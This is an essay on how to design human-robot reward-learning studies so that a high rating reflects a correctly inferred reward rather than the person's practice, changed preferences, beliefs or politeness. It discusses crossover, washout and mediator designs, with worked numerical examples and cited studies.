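# Study designs that separate correct reward learning from human accommodation to the robot

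## Why a high rating for a trained robot is ambiguous

Reward learning is a family of methods for teaching a robot what a person wants without specifying it in code. The person demonstrates a task, corrects the robot's movements or picks the better of two movements. The robot uses this input to estimate a scoring rule for behaviour, called the inferred reward, and then chooses the behaviour that scores best. Researchers usually ask the person to rate the result, and they take a high rating as a sign that the robot learned what the person wanted.

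People change during training, as the robot does. They get better at handling the robot, come to accept its habits, and expect it to be good because it learned from them. Any of these changes can raise the robot's rating even if the reward it inferred is still wrong. Experimenters can separate these causes by changing the order in which people meet different robots, running control robots that never learn, giving people a robot that someone else trained, or asking strangers to rate the robot.

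### A person teaches a robot and rates it

*MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) presents a method for learning from interventions, in which a person takes over the robot's controls. Ten people aged 20 to 28 supervised a small robot arm as it tried to put an octagonal block through the matching hole in a wooden box. The arm started with a mediocre policy (a rule that picks an action in each situation) and could not finish the task. Participants first practised with the controls and watched three runs of the arm using its initial policy. In one procedure, they then oversaw five runs, taking control whenever they liked. The arm retrained on those runs, and participants watched the result and rated both the initial and final policies. In the other procedure, training took place in five rounds of two runs each, and participants watched and rated the updated arm after every round. Most participants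 rated the method's effectiveness and speed of adaptation as adequate.

Korkmaz and Bıyık mainly wanted to know whether their model could predict when people intervene, and it did so better than two simpler predictors. The ratings were secondary. But having people teach a robot, watch it, and then rate it is the usual procedure in this field, and many studies rely on it more than this one does.

The MILE arm learns a policy without an explicit reward, though a reward is implicit in how it interprets the person. The model assumes that people take over when they judge the action they would choose to be clearly better than the one they expect from the robot. How much better it must be depends on the effort of taking over. On this assumption, a person who sits still is also telling the robot that its action was good enough.

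Other methods estimate the reward explicitly. *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard approach. Software represents each movement as a short list of numbers, called features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. A user who wants the robot to hand over an item as fast as possible has different weights from one who wants the arm to stay well clear of a family heirloom. The user ranks a handful of movements from worst to best. The algorithm assumes that people usually, though not always, rank a movement with a higher reward above one with a lower reward, and it shifts its estimate towards weights that make the observed ranking likely. After enough rankings, the robot can search for the movement that scores highest under the inferred reward.

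When a person rates a trained robot's movement highly, or chooses it over another, that endorsement reflects both the person and the robot at that point in their interaction.

### Four kinds of accommodation

Accommodation is any change in the person, rather than in the robot's reward, that raises endorsement. It includes changes in skill, preferences, and beliefs, as well as politeness in reporting. Korkmaz and Bıyık open their paper with a household robot that loads a dishwasher, and that robot can illustrate all four.

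Suppose the gripper fumbles plates that lie at odd angles, so its owner learns to stack them to the left of the sink, all facing the same way. Breakages stop and the rating goes up, even though the robot has learned nothing. Research on muscle-controlled prostheses suggests how large this effect can be. *Effect of User Practice on Prosthetic Finger Control* describes an experiment in which Jiang and colleagues compared three algorithms for turning muscle signals into wrist movements. The algorithms differed in accuracy on recorded data but performed about equally well in live use, because people watched the result and corrected for errors as they went. *Learning to operate a high-dimensional hand via a low-dimensional controller* cites studies suggesting that users can learn almost any mapping from their own movements to a machine's, intuitive or not.

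A change in the owner's preferences is a more fundamental kind of accommodation. For example, the owner used to want the glasses at the back of the top rack, but the robot puts them at the front. A month later, she finds the front handier and would load them there herself. Her rating is sincere and her competence may not have changed, but the robot now matches her preferences because they have changed.

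Believing that a robot has been trained changes how a user interprets its behavior. If she is told that the robot has studied her corrections, she takes a slanted bowl as something it learned from her. She would have called the same slant a mistake in a robot with factory settings. A user's impression of whether a robot is learning can also be wrong. Dennler and colleagues simulated 100 users with known reward weights and compared methods for choosing which movements to show them. One method chose the most informative movements. Their own method also favored movements that the user seemed to like. With eight features, both methods tracked the users' true weights about equally well across thirty rankings (0.85 and 0.83 on a measure where 1 is best). Yet the movements shown had an average reward of about zero under the informative method and 0.75 under the other. A real person using the informative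 method would be teaching the robot successfully but seeing no improvement. Dennler and colleagues argue that showing better movements strengthens the user's sense that the system is learning. If so, that sense is a poor gauge of how accurate the inferred reward is.

Politeness raises the rating an owner reports without changing her opinion. She may think the robot's loading is mediocre but give it six out of seven because the engineer who spent the afternoon installing the robot is standing in her kitchen with a questionnaire.

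### Three things that change at once

Y(r, h, b) is the rating a person gives when the robot optimises reward r and the person has exposure h and belief b about the robot's learning. Exposure is the rater's history of contact with the robot behaviour in question before the rating. It covers how much contact the rater had, which version of the robot it was with, and whether the rater interacted with the robot or only watched it.

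Skill and preference change enter through h, since both result from contact with the robot. Belief enters separately, as b. Politeness affects how people turn an opinion into a number, so it is part of the function Y itself. It probably depends on both h and b, because someone who has spent an hour teaching a robot and thinks the experimenter's algorithm is being tested has more reason to rate it kindly than a passer-by does.

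A before-and-after study collects Y(r₀, h₀, b₀) at the start and Y(r₁, h₁, b₁) at the end. The difference between them splits into three steps:

A person may rate a robot higher after training because the robot has a new reward, because the person has had more exposure to it, or because the person's belief has changed. If Y(r, h, b) is the rating under reward r, exposure h and belief b, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mark values before and after training, the total change in rating is the sum of three parts:
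Y(r₁, h₁, b₁) − Y(r₀, h₀, b₀)
= [Y(r₁, h₀, b₀) − Y(r₀, h₀, b₀)], the new reward
+ [Y(r₁, h₁, b₀) − Y(r₁, h₀, b₀)], the added exposure
+ [Y(r₁, h₁, b₁) − Y(r₁, h₁, b₀)], the changed belief.
The total alone doesn't show how much of the change came from each part.

The study measures only the two end points. The ratings in between would come from people it did not include, such as a newcomer who meets the fully trained robot without knowing that it has learned anything. Invented ratings on a seven-point scale illustrate what can be missed without them.

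| Rating | Household A | Household B |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, Y(r₀, h₀, b₀) | 3 | 3 |
| With only the reward changed, Y(r₁, h₀, b₀) | 6 | 3 |
| With exposure changed as well, Y(r₁, h₁, b₀) | 6 | 5 |
| At the end, Y(r₁, h₁, b₁) | 6 | 6 |

The owners in households A and B both rate their robot three before training and six after, so a researcher can't tell from the ratings alone why they rose. In household A, the robot learned a better reward, and the owner's adjustment to it added nothing. In household B, the new reward was no improvement, and the rating rose entirely because of the owner's practice with the robot and expectation that it would get better.

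Statisticians call effects aliased when a design always varies them together, so that its data cannot separate them. Reward, exposure and belief are aliased in any study of this form. MILE's second procedure collects a rating after every round, but all three variables advance together each round, so adding more rounds does not separate them. In MILE's first procedure, participants had the same total practice for both ratings if they gave both at the end. Even then, they knew which arm they had taught, and they had struggled with the initial policy for five runs but only watched the final one.

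The three steps can also vary in size. An owner who has learned to stack plates to suit one version of the robot may find that the same stacking hinders the next version, so the value of exposure depends on which reward the robot is running. Some skill also improves the learned reward, because a participant who gets better at using the controls gives cleaner corrections and the arm learns more from them. That gain counts toward r, as the researcher wants, and not toward accommodation.

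### What "correct" can mean without a true reward

With simulated users, researchers can check directly whether the robot learned the right reward. Dennler and colleagues drew each user's true weights, so they could measure the angle between those and the robot's estimate. Success in the MILE task also doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, because the block either goes through the hole or does not. In a separate experiment with a human operator, the arm reached an 80% success rate after four rounds of training. Neither kind of check is available for how someone likes their dishwasher loaded, so researchers have to use a substitute.

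One substitute is to elicit the person's preferences before the robot arrives and later check whether the inferred reward matches them. The robot then gets no credit for persuading its owner to change their preferences. However, people may have no settled view about behaviour they have never seen, and the view they report may be easily changed. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, cite evidence that people's assessments of their own values shift with details as slight as the order of the questions. A person's own conduct is not a safe guide to what they want from a machine either, since people can prefer an automated car that drives differently from them.

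A robot can fit its owner's preferences after exposure either because she learned what she likes by trying it or because she resigned herself to what the robot does. If she discovers that glasses are handier at the front, she has arguably learned something, and it seems pedantic to mark the robot wrong for putting them there. But judged by her preferences after exposure, the robot would also get full marks if it had simply persisted until she stopped objecting. Distinguishing the two cases requires an account of which changes in preference count as improvements, which a rating scale does not provide.

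The third option is to give up on a true reward and test whether the inferred reward is better than specified alternatives, such as the factory setting or the reward that the robot inferred for the neighbour. This is the most practical of the three, since it needs only two robots and a rater. The test is only as demanding as the alternative, however. Beating the neighbour's reward shows that the robot learned something particular to this person, but beating a random reward shows very little. The rater also still compares the robots at some level of exposure and under some belief, so choosing between earlier and later preferences remains a problem, though a milder one.

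A robot that puts the glasses at the front is wrong by the owner's earlier preferences and right by her later ones, so whether it beats a robot that puts them at the back depends on when she is asked. A study that reports a correct reward is incomplete unless it says which preferences it means.

A high rating for a trained robot may partly reflect the owner's skill at working with it. A household in which owner and robot get the dishes done without breakages is a good outcome, and for a prosthetic hand, success as a pair may be the only outcome that matters. But people can improve with practice even when the machine doesn't change, so their improvement carries no information about its reward. This matters when the reward has to work without the practised person. If a guest leaves the plates in a heap, the family moves to another kitchen, or the manufacturer copies the reward into a thousand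 other robots, the part of the rating that came from how the owner stacked the plates no longer applies.

### Watching the person does not settle it

One possible solution is to measure the person as closely as the robot. If instruments could track the user's adaptation from minute to minute, researchers could subtract it and see what remains. Researchers on neural interfaces, which turn signals from nerves or muscles into commands for a device, have gone furthest with this approach. They use the term "co-adaptation" for user and machine adjusting to each other, although Kumar, Chen and Wang (2024), in *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, note that authors sometimes use it interchangeably with "co-learning". There is little doubt that users adjust. Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026), in *From Neurons to Conversation*, a review of brain interfaces for speech, describe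 closed-loop experiments in which users changed their neural strategies in response to the decoder, the algorithm that translates the signals.

*Predicting and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, by Madduri, Yamagami and colleagues, is the most thorough attempt to measure both sides at once. It appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026 under a slightly different title. Madduri's doctoral thesis, *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces* (2024), describes the methods in full. Fourteen people wore a patch of 64 electrodes on the forearm and tried to keep a cursor on a target that moved unpredictably around a screen. A decoder turned the 64 muscle signals into a cursor velocity. It began each five-minute trial with random settings, so participants had little control over the cursor at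 first. About every 20 seconds, it calculated which settings would have worked best since the last update and moved part of the way towards them.

"Best" combined two costs, tracking error and the size of the decoder's settings, which Madduri calls its effort. The experimenters varied three things: how far the decoder moved at each update (a quarter of the way or three quarters), how heavily effort counted, and which of two random settings the decoder started from. Each participant went through all eight combinations in shuffled order, took a break, and went through them again.

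Madduri estimated how the person controlled the cursor by fitting a linear rule, called the encoder, to each 20-second window in which the decoder did not change. The encoder predicted the 64 muscle signals from the target's position and velocity and the cursor's error in both, all of which the person could see. Cursor movements reconstructed from the encoder accounted for roughly three quarters of the variation in the real ones.

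The team had predicted the results using game theory, modeling the user and decoder as two players that each try to limit both error and effort. Tracking improved within trials, especially when the decoder adapted slowly. Under the fast decoder, the estimated encoders changed less over a trial, and Madduri suggests the decoder may have moved too quickly for users to match. When the decoder put more weight on keeping its own settings small, users' estimated effort rose, with no detectable effect on tracking error. Sam Burden, a senior author, told Gillam (2026), in *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework*, that "we're making devices that adapt to you". The team interprets its data as showing that users were also adapting, and that a designer could steer how they did so.

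Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, accepts the experiment but disputes that reading. The objection is to drawing conclusions about the person from the estimated encoder.

At each moment the person sees the task state x and produces muscle activity u according to a rule U, which may change over time. The decoder D turns u into cursor movement, which helps determine the next x. The analyst sees x and u but not U, and for each time window computes the matrix Ê that minimises the sum of ‖u − Êx‖². If Ê differs between windows, the analyst concludes that the person changed. This conclusion is safe only if different histories of U always produce different histories of Ê.

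Waggoner proves that the sequence of estimates cannot be used to distinguish a fixed user from a changing one by constructing an example of each. User A always responds with u = E\*x. User B responds with u = (E\* + Δ)x, where Δ varies over time but the sum of u·xᵀ over each window still equals E\* times the sum of x·xᵀ. The regression uses only these two sums, so it returns Ê = E\* for both users.

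In an example with a single task variable, user A responds to every error with a gain of 1.0. User B responds with a gain of 1.2 in the first half of a window and 0.8 in the second, with errors of the same size in both halves. The fitted gain is 1.0 for both users.

The reverse confusion matters more in practice. Waggoner points out that the decoder's updates change which states the person encounters, and that this alone can change the estimate even when the person's rule stays the same. For example, a person's muscle response might equal the error up to one unit and then level off. Early in a trial, with a bad decoder, the errors are around two units, the response is one, and the fitted gain is 0.5. Later the errors shrink to half a unit, the response is also half a unit, and the fitted gain doubles to 1.0, although the person has followed the same rule throughout.

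This non-identifiability is less damaging than the word may suggest. The formal construction works for changes that cancel out within a window, or that involve combinations of task variables that never came up. If a person with a simple linear rule drifted steadily from one window to the next, Ê would normally change too. The theorem shows that the estimates do not uniquely determine the user's encoder, but it gives no reason to think that Madduri's fourteen participants stayed the same. There is evidence that they changed, because their tracking error in the middle and at the end of trials was lower in the second block than in the first, although both blocks contained the same eight decoder settings. This comparison does not use the encoder estimates. The experimenters repeated the machine's conditions so that only the participants' history differed, though the comparison cannot show what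 had changed in the participants.

Waggoner's main remedy follows the same logic. It adds a small random disturbance δ to the decoder D, so that the decoder uses D + δ, with δ drawn independently of everything the user and the decoder have done so far. Ordinary decoder updates are partly a response to the user, which makes their effects hard to separate from the user's. Because the disturbance is independent of both, whatever regularly follows it must be its effect. With enough disturbances, the analyst can separate the person's reaction from the drift in the states that the person happens to meet. Waggoner also suggests models that restrict how the user's hidden state may evolve, and longer experiments that restart the decoder less often.

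The user's contribution is easier to study with the muscle interface than with a home robot. The goal is on the screen, the experimenters know every number in the decoder, and 64 channels record what the person does. In a study of inferred rewards, the goal is in the person's head, and there may be only one rating per round. If the richer data leave the user's contribution unresolved, the sparser data are unlikely to resolve it. The same kind of probe still applies, however. Experimenters would randomly change r while holding h and b fixed, then measure the effect on Y.

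An older result shows that even complete observation of a person's behaviour would not reveal their reward. Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward and a planner that turns the reward into behaviour, including biases and mistakes. Even if an observer knew what the person would do in every situation, any reward would remain possible, because some planner would turn it into exactly that behaviour. Someone who always loads the knives point down may want them that way and be competent, want the opposite and always act against that wish, or want nothing and act from fixed habit. Preferring the simplest explanation, the usual recourse, does not rule out the last two. In any reasonable programming language, the account in which people act against their wishes takes hardly more code than the one in which they are competent, and the account from habit is among the shortest of all. To choose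 between them, an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which do not come from the data. The methods of Korkmaz and Bıyık and of Dennler and colleagues each make one such assumption, that people tend to choose what is better by their own reward.

A rating is behaviour too, so reading a six as "she likes it" also requires an assumption. Comparing two ratings requires a weaker one. If each rating is the person's liking for the behaviour plus an amount for practice, expectation and good manners that depends only on h and b, that amount cancels in the difference Y(r₁, h, b) − Y(r₂, h, b), however large it is. When r₁ is the reward that the robot inferred for this rater and r₂ is a comparison reward, the difference is the match effect, which any test of whether the robot learned this person's reward should look for. If people are more generous to bad robots than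 to good ones, the match effect shrinks but keeps its sign. If a rater has practised with r₁ but never met r₂, the first rating also includes a familiarity effect, a bonus for the behaviour they practised with, whoever's reward produced it. Subtraction does not remove this effect, because it depends on the reward and the exposure together.

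## Crossover and washout designs

A match effect is a difference between two ratings, and the easiest way to collect both is to have each person use two robots. Robot A runs the reward it inferred for that person, and robot B runs a comparison reward such as the factory setting. In a crossover design, a coin toss decides which robot each participant uses first, and the participant rates each robot at the end of its session. Statisticians call the sessions periods and the two orders sequences, written AB and BA.

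A crossover compares each person with herself, which removes the differences between generous and harsh raters. Those differences can be larger than the difference between the robots. Shi and Ye (2023) show in *Behavioral Carry-Over Effect and Power Consideration in Crossover Trials* that, in the simplest case, a crossover needs (1 − ρ)/2 times as many people as an experiment in which each person meets only one robot, where ρ is the correlation between a person's two ratings. With a correlation of 0.5, a crossover needs ten people instead of forty. This makes the design appealing for robot studies, many of which have only ten or twenty participants.

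Randomizing the order by coin toss also protects the comparison against anything that changes with time alone. If everyone is tired by the second session and rates half a point lower, robot A loses half a point in one order and robot B loses it in the other, so fatigue doesn't bias the comparison. Carryover, the effect of an earlier condition on ratings in a later one, is harder to deal with because it may depend on which robot came first.

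### A true effect of 1.0 and an estimate of 0.75

Suppose that people who have used neither A nor B before would rate A at 5.0 and B at 4.0, so the true effect is 1.0 point. An hour with A adds 0.6 to the rating of whatever they use next, perhaps because A responds well enough for people to learn how the arm moves, while an hour with B adds only 0.1.

The AB group gives A 5.0 and then gives B 4.6. The BA group gives B 4.0 and then gives A 5.1. So A leads by 1.0 in the first period and by only 0.5 in the second. The usual analysis averages the two periods and reports 0.75. Writing c_A and c_B for the carryover from each robot, the general rule is

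pooled estimate = true effect − (c_A − c_B)/2.

The bias vanishes only if the two carryovers are equal. Ho and Min (2025) stress in *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs* that researchers who balance the order of conditions rely on this equality and usually cannot verify it beforehand.

The bias in the example works against A, but bias in A's favour is more worrying for anyone asking whether A's reward is right. Suppose the hour with A teaches the owner to stack plates in a way that obstructs B, so that c_A is −0.6 and c_B is zero. The estimate rises to 1.3, and the extra 0.3 is accommodation to A that the analysis attributes to A's reward. Shi and Ye show that carryover in this direction gives a one-sided test too many false positives. Carryover in the opposite direction only makes the test miss real effects.

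Jiang and Ding (2026), in *Principled analysis of crossover designs*, work out what such an experiment can estimate. They assume that a person's rating does not depend on robots still to come, and otherwise let carryover take any form. With only the AB and BA sequences, the only weighted sum of group averages that estimates the first-period effect without bias is the AB group's average first rating minus the BA group's. No weighted sum gives an unbiased estimate of the second-period effect or of the carryover. For people who began with A, for example, the second-period effect compares their second ratings of A with their second ratings of B, but none of them met A twice. If A's lead over B falls from 1 in the first period to 0.5 in the second, A may have carried over more than B did, or A's advantage may halve once people have settled in. These two explanations are aliased, meaning that the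 ratings from this design cannot be used to distinguish them.

Jiang and Ding show that if carryover is zero, researchers can also estimate the second-period effect without bias, and if the effect is constant over time as well, they can pool the periods. Assuming zero carryover may be reasonable for a short-acting pill. But in a study of robots that learn from people, much of the carryover is accommodation, so an analyst who sets it to zero has assumed part of what the study is meant to find out.

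Shi and Ye recount that Grizzle proposed in 1965 to test for carryover first and drop the second period's data if the test found any. They add that Freeman criticised this procedure in 1989 because it has low power and can inflate false positives in the final analysis. The worked example shows why the power is low. The only sign of unequal carryover is that the AB group's two ratings add up to 9.6 and the BA group's to 9.1. This comparison is between different people, so it is affected by how generous or harsh each rater is, and the study recruited few people because its designers expected the crossover to remove that variation.

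### Adding AA and BB

Giving some people the same robot in both periods fixes this problem. Randomizing people again before the second period, independently of their first assignment, produces four sequences: AA, AB, BA and BB. Jiang and Ding prove that this design identifies the effect of the robot in both periods and the effect of the earlier robot on the later rating. The table continues the invented example and adds a case in which both robots have equal carryover effects.

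| Sequence | First rating | Second rating if A carries over 0.6 and B 0.1 | Second rating if both carry over 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 5.0 | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| AB | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| BA | 4.0 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| BB | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.4 |

In the second period, the AB and BB groups both rate robot B and differ only in which robot they used first. With unequal carryover, their ratings are 4.6 and 4.1, and the 0.5 difference is how much A's carryover exceeds B's. Comparing the AA and BA groups, which both rate robot A, gives the same difference. In effect, the design crosses the robot used first with the robot being tested.

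It recovers the difference of 0.5 but not the 0.6 and the 0.1 separately, because everyone has already used a robot by the second period. Ho and Min define the missing quantity as the rating a person would give if she joined the study at the second period with no earlier exposure, which a crossover never measures. An experimenter could approximate it by adding a fifth group that does something unrelated in the first period and then uses B.

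Ho and Min favour this second randomisation over the ordinary crossover, although they would rather researchers avoided such designs for estimating average effects unless recruitment leaves no alternative. They also describe a version for experiments where one condition, such as a placebo, has no lasting effect. In that version, only the people who started with that condition are randomised again. It is hard to think of a robot that would qualify, because people learn how the arm moves even when they use a bad one.

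The last column of the table shows what happens when carryover is equal. The AB and BB groups are both at 4.4, so the comparison that revealed unequal carryover now shows no difference. Every second rating is 0.4 higher than a newcomer's would be. The ratings would be the same if there were no carryover and everyone became 0.4 more generous in the second session for some other reason. The estimate of A's advantage is still correct, at 1.0. But people who have become better at working with robots in general, or fonder of the experimenter, have accommodated in this way, and we cannot distinguish that accommodation from the effect of time using these data.

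This ambiguity is easy to overlook in real data. In *Biomechanics do not predict perceptual and cognitive consequences of force augmentation* (Molina-Sanchez, Missiroli and colleagues, 2026), 32 people did a set of tasks with and without a soft suit that helps bend the elbow, in two sessions whose order was balanced across participants. In one task, they lifted boxes and estimated their weight. The suit cut biceps activity by about 31%, whichever session came first. It also made boxes feel lighter on average, but how much lighter depended strongly on session order. Molina-Sanchez and colleagues conclude that people's initial experience shaped how the suit affected their perception.

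In a two-session crossover, though, such a dependence on order is arithmetically identical to a change between sessions. In the equal-carryover column, the AB group rates A 0.6 above B (5.0 against 4.4), and the BA group rates A 1.4 above B (5.4 against 4.0). A's advantage seems to depend heavily on which robot came first, but the two groups differ only because second ratings went up by 0.4. The participants with the suit may likewise have judged weights differently in their second session whatever they were wearing. Groups that wore the suit twice or not at all would help to show whether they did. Either way, people's judgements changed between sessions while the suit's effect on the biceps held steady.

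### Washing out a drug and washing out a skill

The traditional way to limit carryover is a washout, a gap or neutral task between conditions. A pharmacologist knows roughly how long a drug stays in the blood and can wait until it has gone. A gap also helps with some of the effects of working with a robot, since tired arms recover and annoyance at a dropped bowl probably fades by the next day.

Skills and preferences that a person acquires while using a robot can outlast a washout. An owner who has learned to stack plates to the left of the sink will still know how to do it a month later, and if she has come to prefer the glasses at the front of the rack, she has no reason to change her mind after two weeks without a robot. Jiang and Ding list learning and adaptation among the effects that can outlast a washout. Shi and Ye use the term "behavioral carry-over" for a treatment's effect on later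 outcomes through changes in a person's behaviour, and they consider it hard to remove by waiting.

Shi and Ye's main example is REACH, a trial of HIV prevention in 247 girls and young women aged 16 to 21. Participants used a vaginal ring, replaced monthly, for six months and a daily pill for another six, in random order. There was no drug-free washout because withholding protection would have been unethical. Shi and Ye worried that women who began with the ring, which takes almost no effort to use, would find the switch to daily pills especially tiresome. In the first period, 55.6% of those assigned the ring used it consistently, compared with 48.0% of those assigned the pill, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. After the groups switched, the figures were 52.8% for the ring and 44.4% for the pill, a difference of 8.4 points. Shi and Ye conclude that carryover is unlikely to have altered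 the result much.

That is reasonable as a judgement about the ring's advantage, but weaker as evidence that no habits carried over. Equal carryover would leave the two leads the same, and Ho and Min add that sampling noise or opposing biases can also make two periods agree. In their hypothetical example of a failed washout, people who take Ozempic may start to exercise more. A long enough gap clears the drug, but the exercise habit still lowers their blood sugar in the next period, when they are supposed to represent the untreated condition.

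Reward learning adds a problem that drug trials do not have. Robot A cannot use the reward inferred from a person until she has taught it, so everyone in both the AB and BA groups has already spent time correcting an earlier version of A when the experiment begins. The first-period comparison is free of carryover from the test sessions, and Jiang and Ding's result still applies to it, but it estimates the effect of working with A rather than B first among people who have all just trained A. If familiarity adds 0.6 to A's advantage over B and the learned reward adds 0.4, the comparison will give an unbiased estimate of their combined effect, 1.0, rather than of the reward's effect alone.

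Randomising the order of testing cannot undo what happened during teaching. A washout period between teaching and testing would remove only the effects that fade with time. Experimenters can reduce the person's contact with the robot, for example by inferring the reward from her rankings of recorded movements, as Dennler and colleagues do, instead of from an afternoon of operating the robot. Even then, she has watched the robot and knows that she was teaching it.

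### After-effects in a neutral condition

Researchers who study movement get more information from the gap between conditions by returning people to a neutral condition, such as ordinary walking, and measuring how much their behaviour still differs from what it was at the start. This difference is called an after-effect.

*Reinforcement feedback impairs locomotor adaptation and retention* reports an experiment in which participants practised a changed knee bend while walking, with different groups getting different feedback. The experimenters then told everyone to walk normally again. Participants' knees still bent about 2.9 degrees more than before training, and the type of feedback made no detectable difference. When they resumed the task, they made smaller errors than at the start of their first attempt, an advantage known as savings.

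The after-effect and the savings are separate effects of practice. A person's walk could return fully to normal while she still relearned the task faster than a beginner would. A neutral measurement that finds no after-effect therefore does not show that she is a beginner again, which the second period of a crossover requires her to be.

Exoskeletons, which are robots that people wear, have similar aftereffects. In *Short-Term Adaptations to Lifting and Gait Kinematics*, step length and the hip's range of movement fell by 1–2% when people put on a back-support device and rose by 2–3% when they took it off. These measures, along with step width and toe clearance, then kept changing. Designers of crossover experiments try to allow for such effects. In *Effects of an actuated ankle exoskeleton on walking stability in healthy adults*, nine of 18 people used the device first. After a break, they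 walked for five minutes without it to lose their adaptation, then rested again before the experimenters measured their normal walking. The other nine began without the device and skipped this step because they had no adaptation to lose.

Removing the robot changes many things at once, including the weight on the person's legs. The experiment in *Characterization of muscle synergy similarity and adaptation in hip exoskeleton-assisted locomotion* used a neutral condition closer to the assisted one. After each pattern of assistance, participants kept the hip exoskeleton on in a zero-torque mode, in which the motors cancelled the device's friction, inertia and weight but gave no help.

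A study of inferred rewards could do the same with a neutral robot N, which has the same arm and moves in a plain, unchanging way. Participants would rate N at the start, after using A and after using B. Suppose N gets 3.5 at the start, 3.9 from people who have just used A, and 3.6 from people who have just used B. The rise of 0.4 after A combines A's after-effect with any effect of rating N a second time. The difference of 0.3 between the groups is due to the robots, because the coin toss decided who used which robot first.

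The after-effect is likely to capture general accommodation better than accommodation to A in particular, because a habit that suits only A may not affect ratings of N. Asking for a rating can also change later ratings. Ho and Min discuss a survey experiment by Clifford and colleagues in which some respondents learned that foreign aid takes up less than 1% of the US federal budget. The estimated effect of this fact on support for aid was noticeably different when respondents had already given their opinion once.

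### Order effects in published robot studies

It is hard to say how large these effects are in practice, because few studies report ratings separately by period. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (Eggers, Dai and Gombolay, 2025) does report them this way. The study gave one robot two faces on a tablet screen, a cute one with large, low-set eyes and a plain one with small eyes set higher up. Fourteen people met both versions. For each, they watched four recorded attempts to pick up a soft toy and put it in place, and pressed keys to praise or criticise what they saw. The participants knew that the robot did not learn from their feedback during the study.

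On a five-point scale, participants gave the first robot they saw an average of 3.86 overall and the second 3.35. If everyone had met the cute robot first, it would have had an advantage of about half a point from order alone. Because the drop is averaged over both faces, it could be due to boredom or to a carryover effect common to both.

The ratings of cuteness follow a different pattern:

| Face | Cuteness when seen first | Cuteness when seen second |
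|---|---|---|
| Cute | 3.71 | 4.29 |
| Plain | 3.14 | 2.43 |

The cute face scored 0.57 higher than the plain face in the first period and 1.86 higher in the second. The pooled difference of 1.21 that Eggers and colleagues report is therefore more than twice the first-period difference, which is the only estimate that carryover cannot affect. They suspect that people used the first robot they met as a baseline, so the second robot's face seemed plainer or cuter by contrast. This kind of carryover would inflate the pooled estimate.

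Another explanation is that the group that started with the plain face may simply have been more generous, since only seven people saw the robots in each order. That group's cuteness ratings added up to 7.43, compared with 6.14 for the group that started with the cute face. Eggers and colleagues propose a washout task between the two robots for future studies but expect some of the effect to persist. That expectation is sound if the cause is a remembered baseline, because a washout task does not make people forget that they have seen a cuter robot.

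Order can also favour whatever comes last. In *The Impact of Gait Pattern Personalization*, Luciani, Poggensee and colleagues (2025) had ten people walk on a treadmill in an exoskeleton that moved their legs along a set path. Each person walked with three gait patterns: a personalised one, the average of a database of 42 walkers, and one chosen at random from that database. A model predicted the personalised pattern from walking speed and characteristics such as height, weight, age and gender. The researchers expected participants to prefer the personalised pattern, but ratings of enjoyment, comfort and naturalness did not differ significantly between the three. However, participants rated whichever pattern they experienced last as more comfortable and more natural.

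The personalised pattern came from body measurements, not an inferred reward, and ten people are too few to rule out a modest benefit. Still, the experiment compares a personalised pattern with a generic one, and getting used to the machine mattered more than personalisation. A study that always tested the personalised pattern last, as a before-and-after study of a learning robot does, might well have reported that personalisation works.

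*Randomised versus fixed trial order in repeated exposure VR studies* (Alam and Bazilinskyy, 2026) examined how a fixed trial order affects conclusions about learning. In the virtual-reality experiment, people stood at a kerb while an automated vehicle approached, and they held down a trigger whenever crossing felt unsafe. The 40 trials varied in whether the vehicle yielded, whether it displayed a signal, and where another pedestrian stood. Fifty people did the trials in the same order, and another fifty each did them in their own random order.

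The shared-sequence and random-order groups both marked crossing as unsafe 34% of the time, and no measure of trigger use or head movement differed reliably on average. However, participants' ratings of how well they understood the vehicle's intention followed different trends across the session in the two groups. The shared sequence happened to place some conditions more often early and others more often late, so the kind of trial changed as participants gained experience. The difference in trends weakened when Alam and Bazilinskyy replaced the trial's position with the participant's earlier exposure to the relevant condition in their analysis.

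The two groups took part at different times, with the shared sequence first, so this was not a randomised comparison of the two schemes. But the reported problem follows from the design alone. The round-by-round ratings that Korkmaz and Bıyık collected also came in a fixed order. Experimenters could instead save each round's version of the robot and play the versions back in random order to test whether people prefer the later ones regardless of when they see them. However, the raters would still have taught the robot and encountered some versions while teaching it.

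### Holding accommodation still

Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, propose a different kind of crossover, which tries to hold constant the mediators, or intermediate steps by which a treatment works. With a dishwasher robot, the treatment is the reward it runs, and a possible mediator is how the owner stacks the plates beforehand. Some of A's advantage may be indirect, because A prompts her to stack in a way that gets better results. The rest is the direct effect, which a researcher can use to judge what A's reward is worth.

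In the first period, the experimenter randomly assigns each owner robot A or B, then records how she stacks the plates and rates the robot. In the second period, she gets the other robot, but the experimenter keeps the stacking the same as in the first. An owner who started with A now rates B on plates stacked for A, a combination she would not have produced herself.

Suppose that people who start with A rate it 6 and then give B, with the stacking held fixed, a 4. People who start with B rate it 3. Writing M(A) and M(B) for the stacking that each robot prompts, A's total advantage of 3 splits into two parts:

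direct: Y(A, M(A)) − Y(B, M(A)) = 6 − 4 = 2
indirect: Y(B, M(A)) − Y(B, M(B)) = 4 − 3 = 1.

The calculation treats the second-period rating of 4 as if it came from the first period. Imai and colleagues therefore have to assume that, on average, there is no carryover and no general change between periods. They also have to assume that stacked plates affect the rating equally whether the experimenter stacks them or the owner does so of her own accord. Without these assumptions, the second period does not help estimate the indirect effect. For outcomes with two values, such as approving or disapproving of the robot, they show that we could not then tell from the data even whether the indirect effect is positive or negative.

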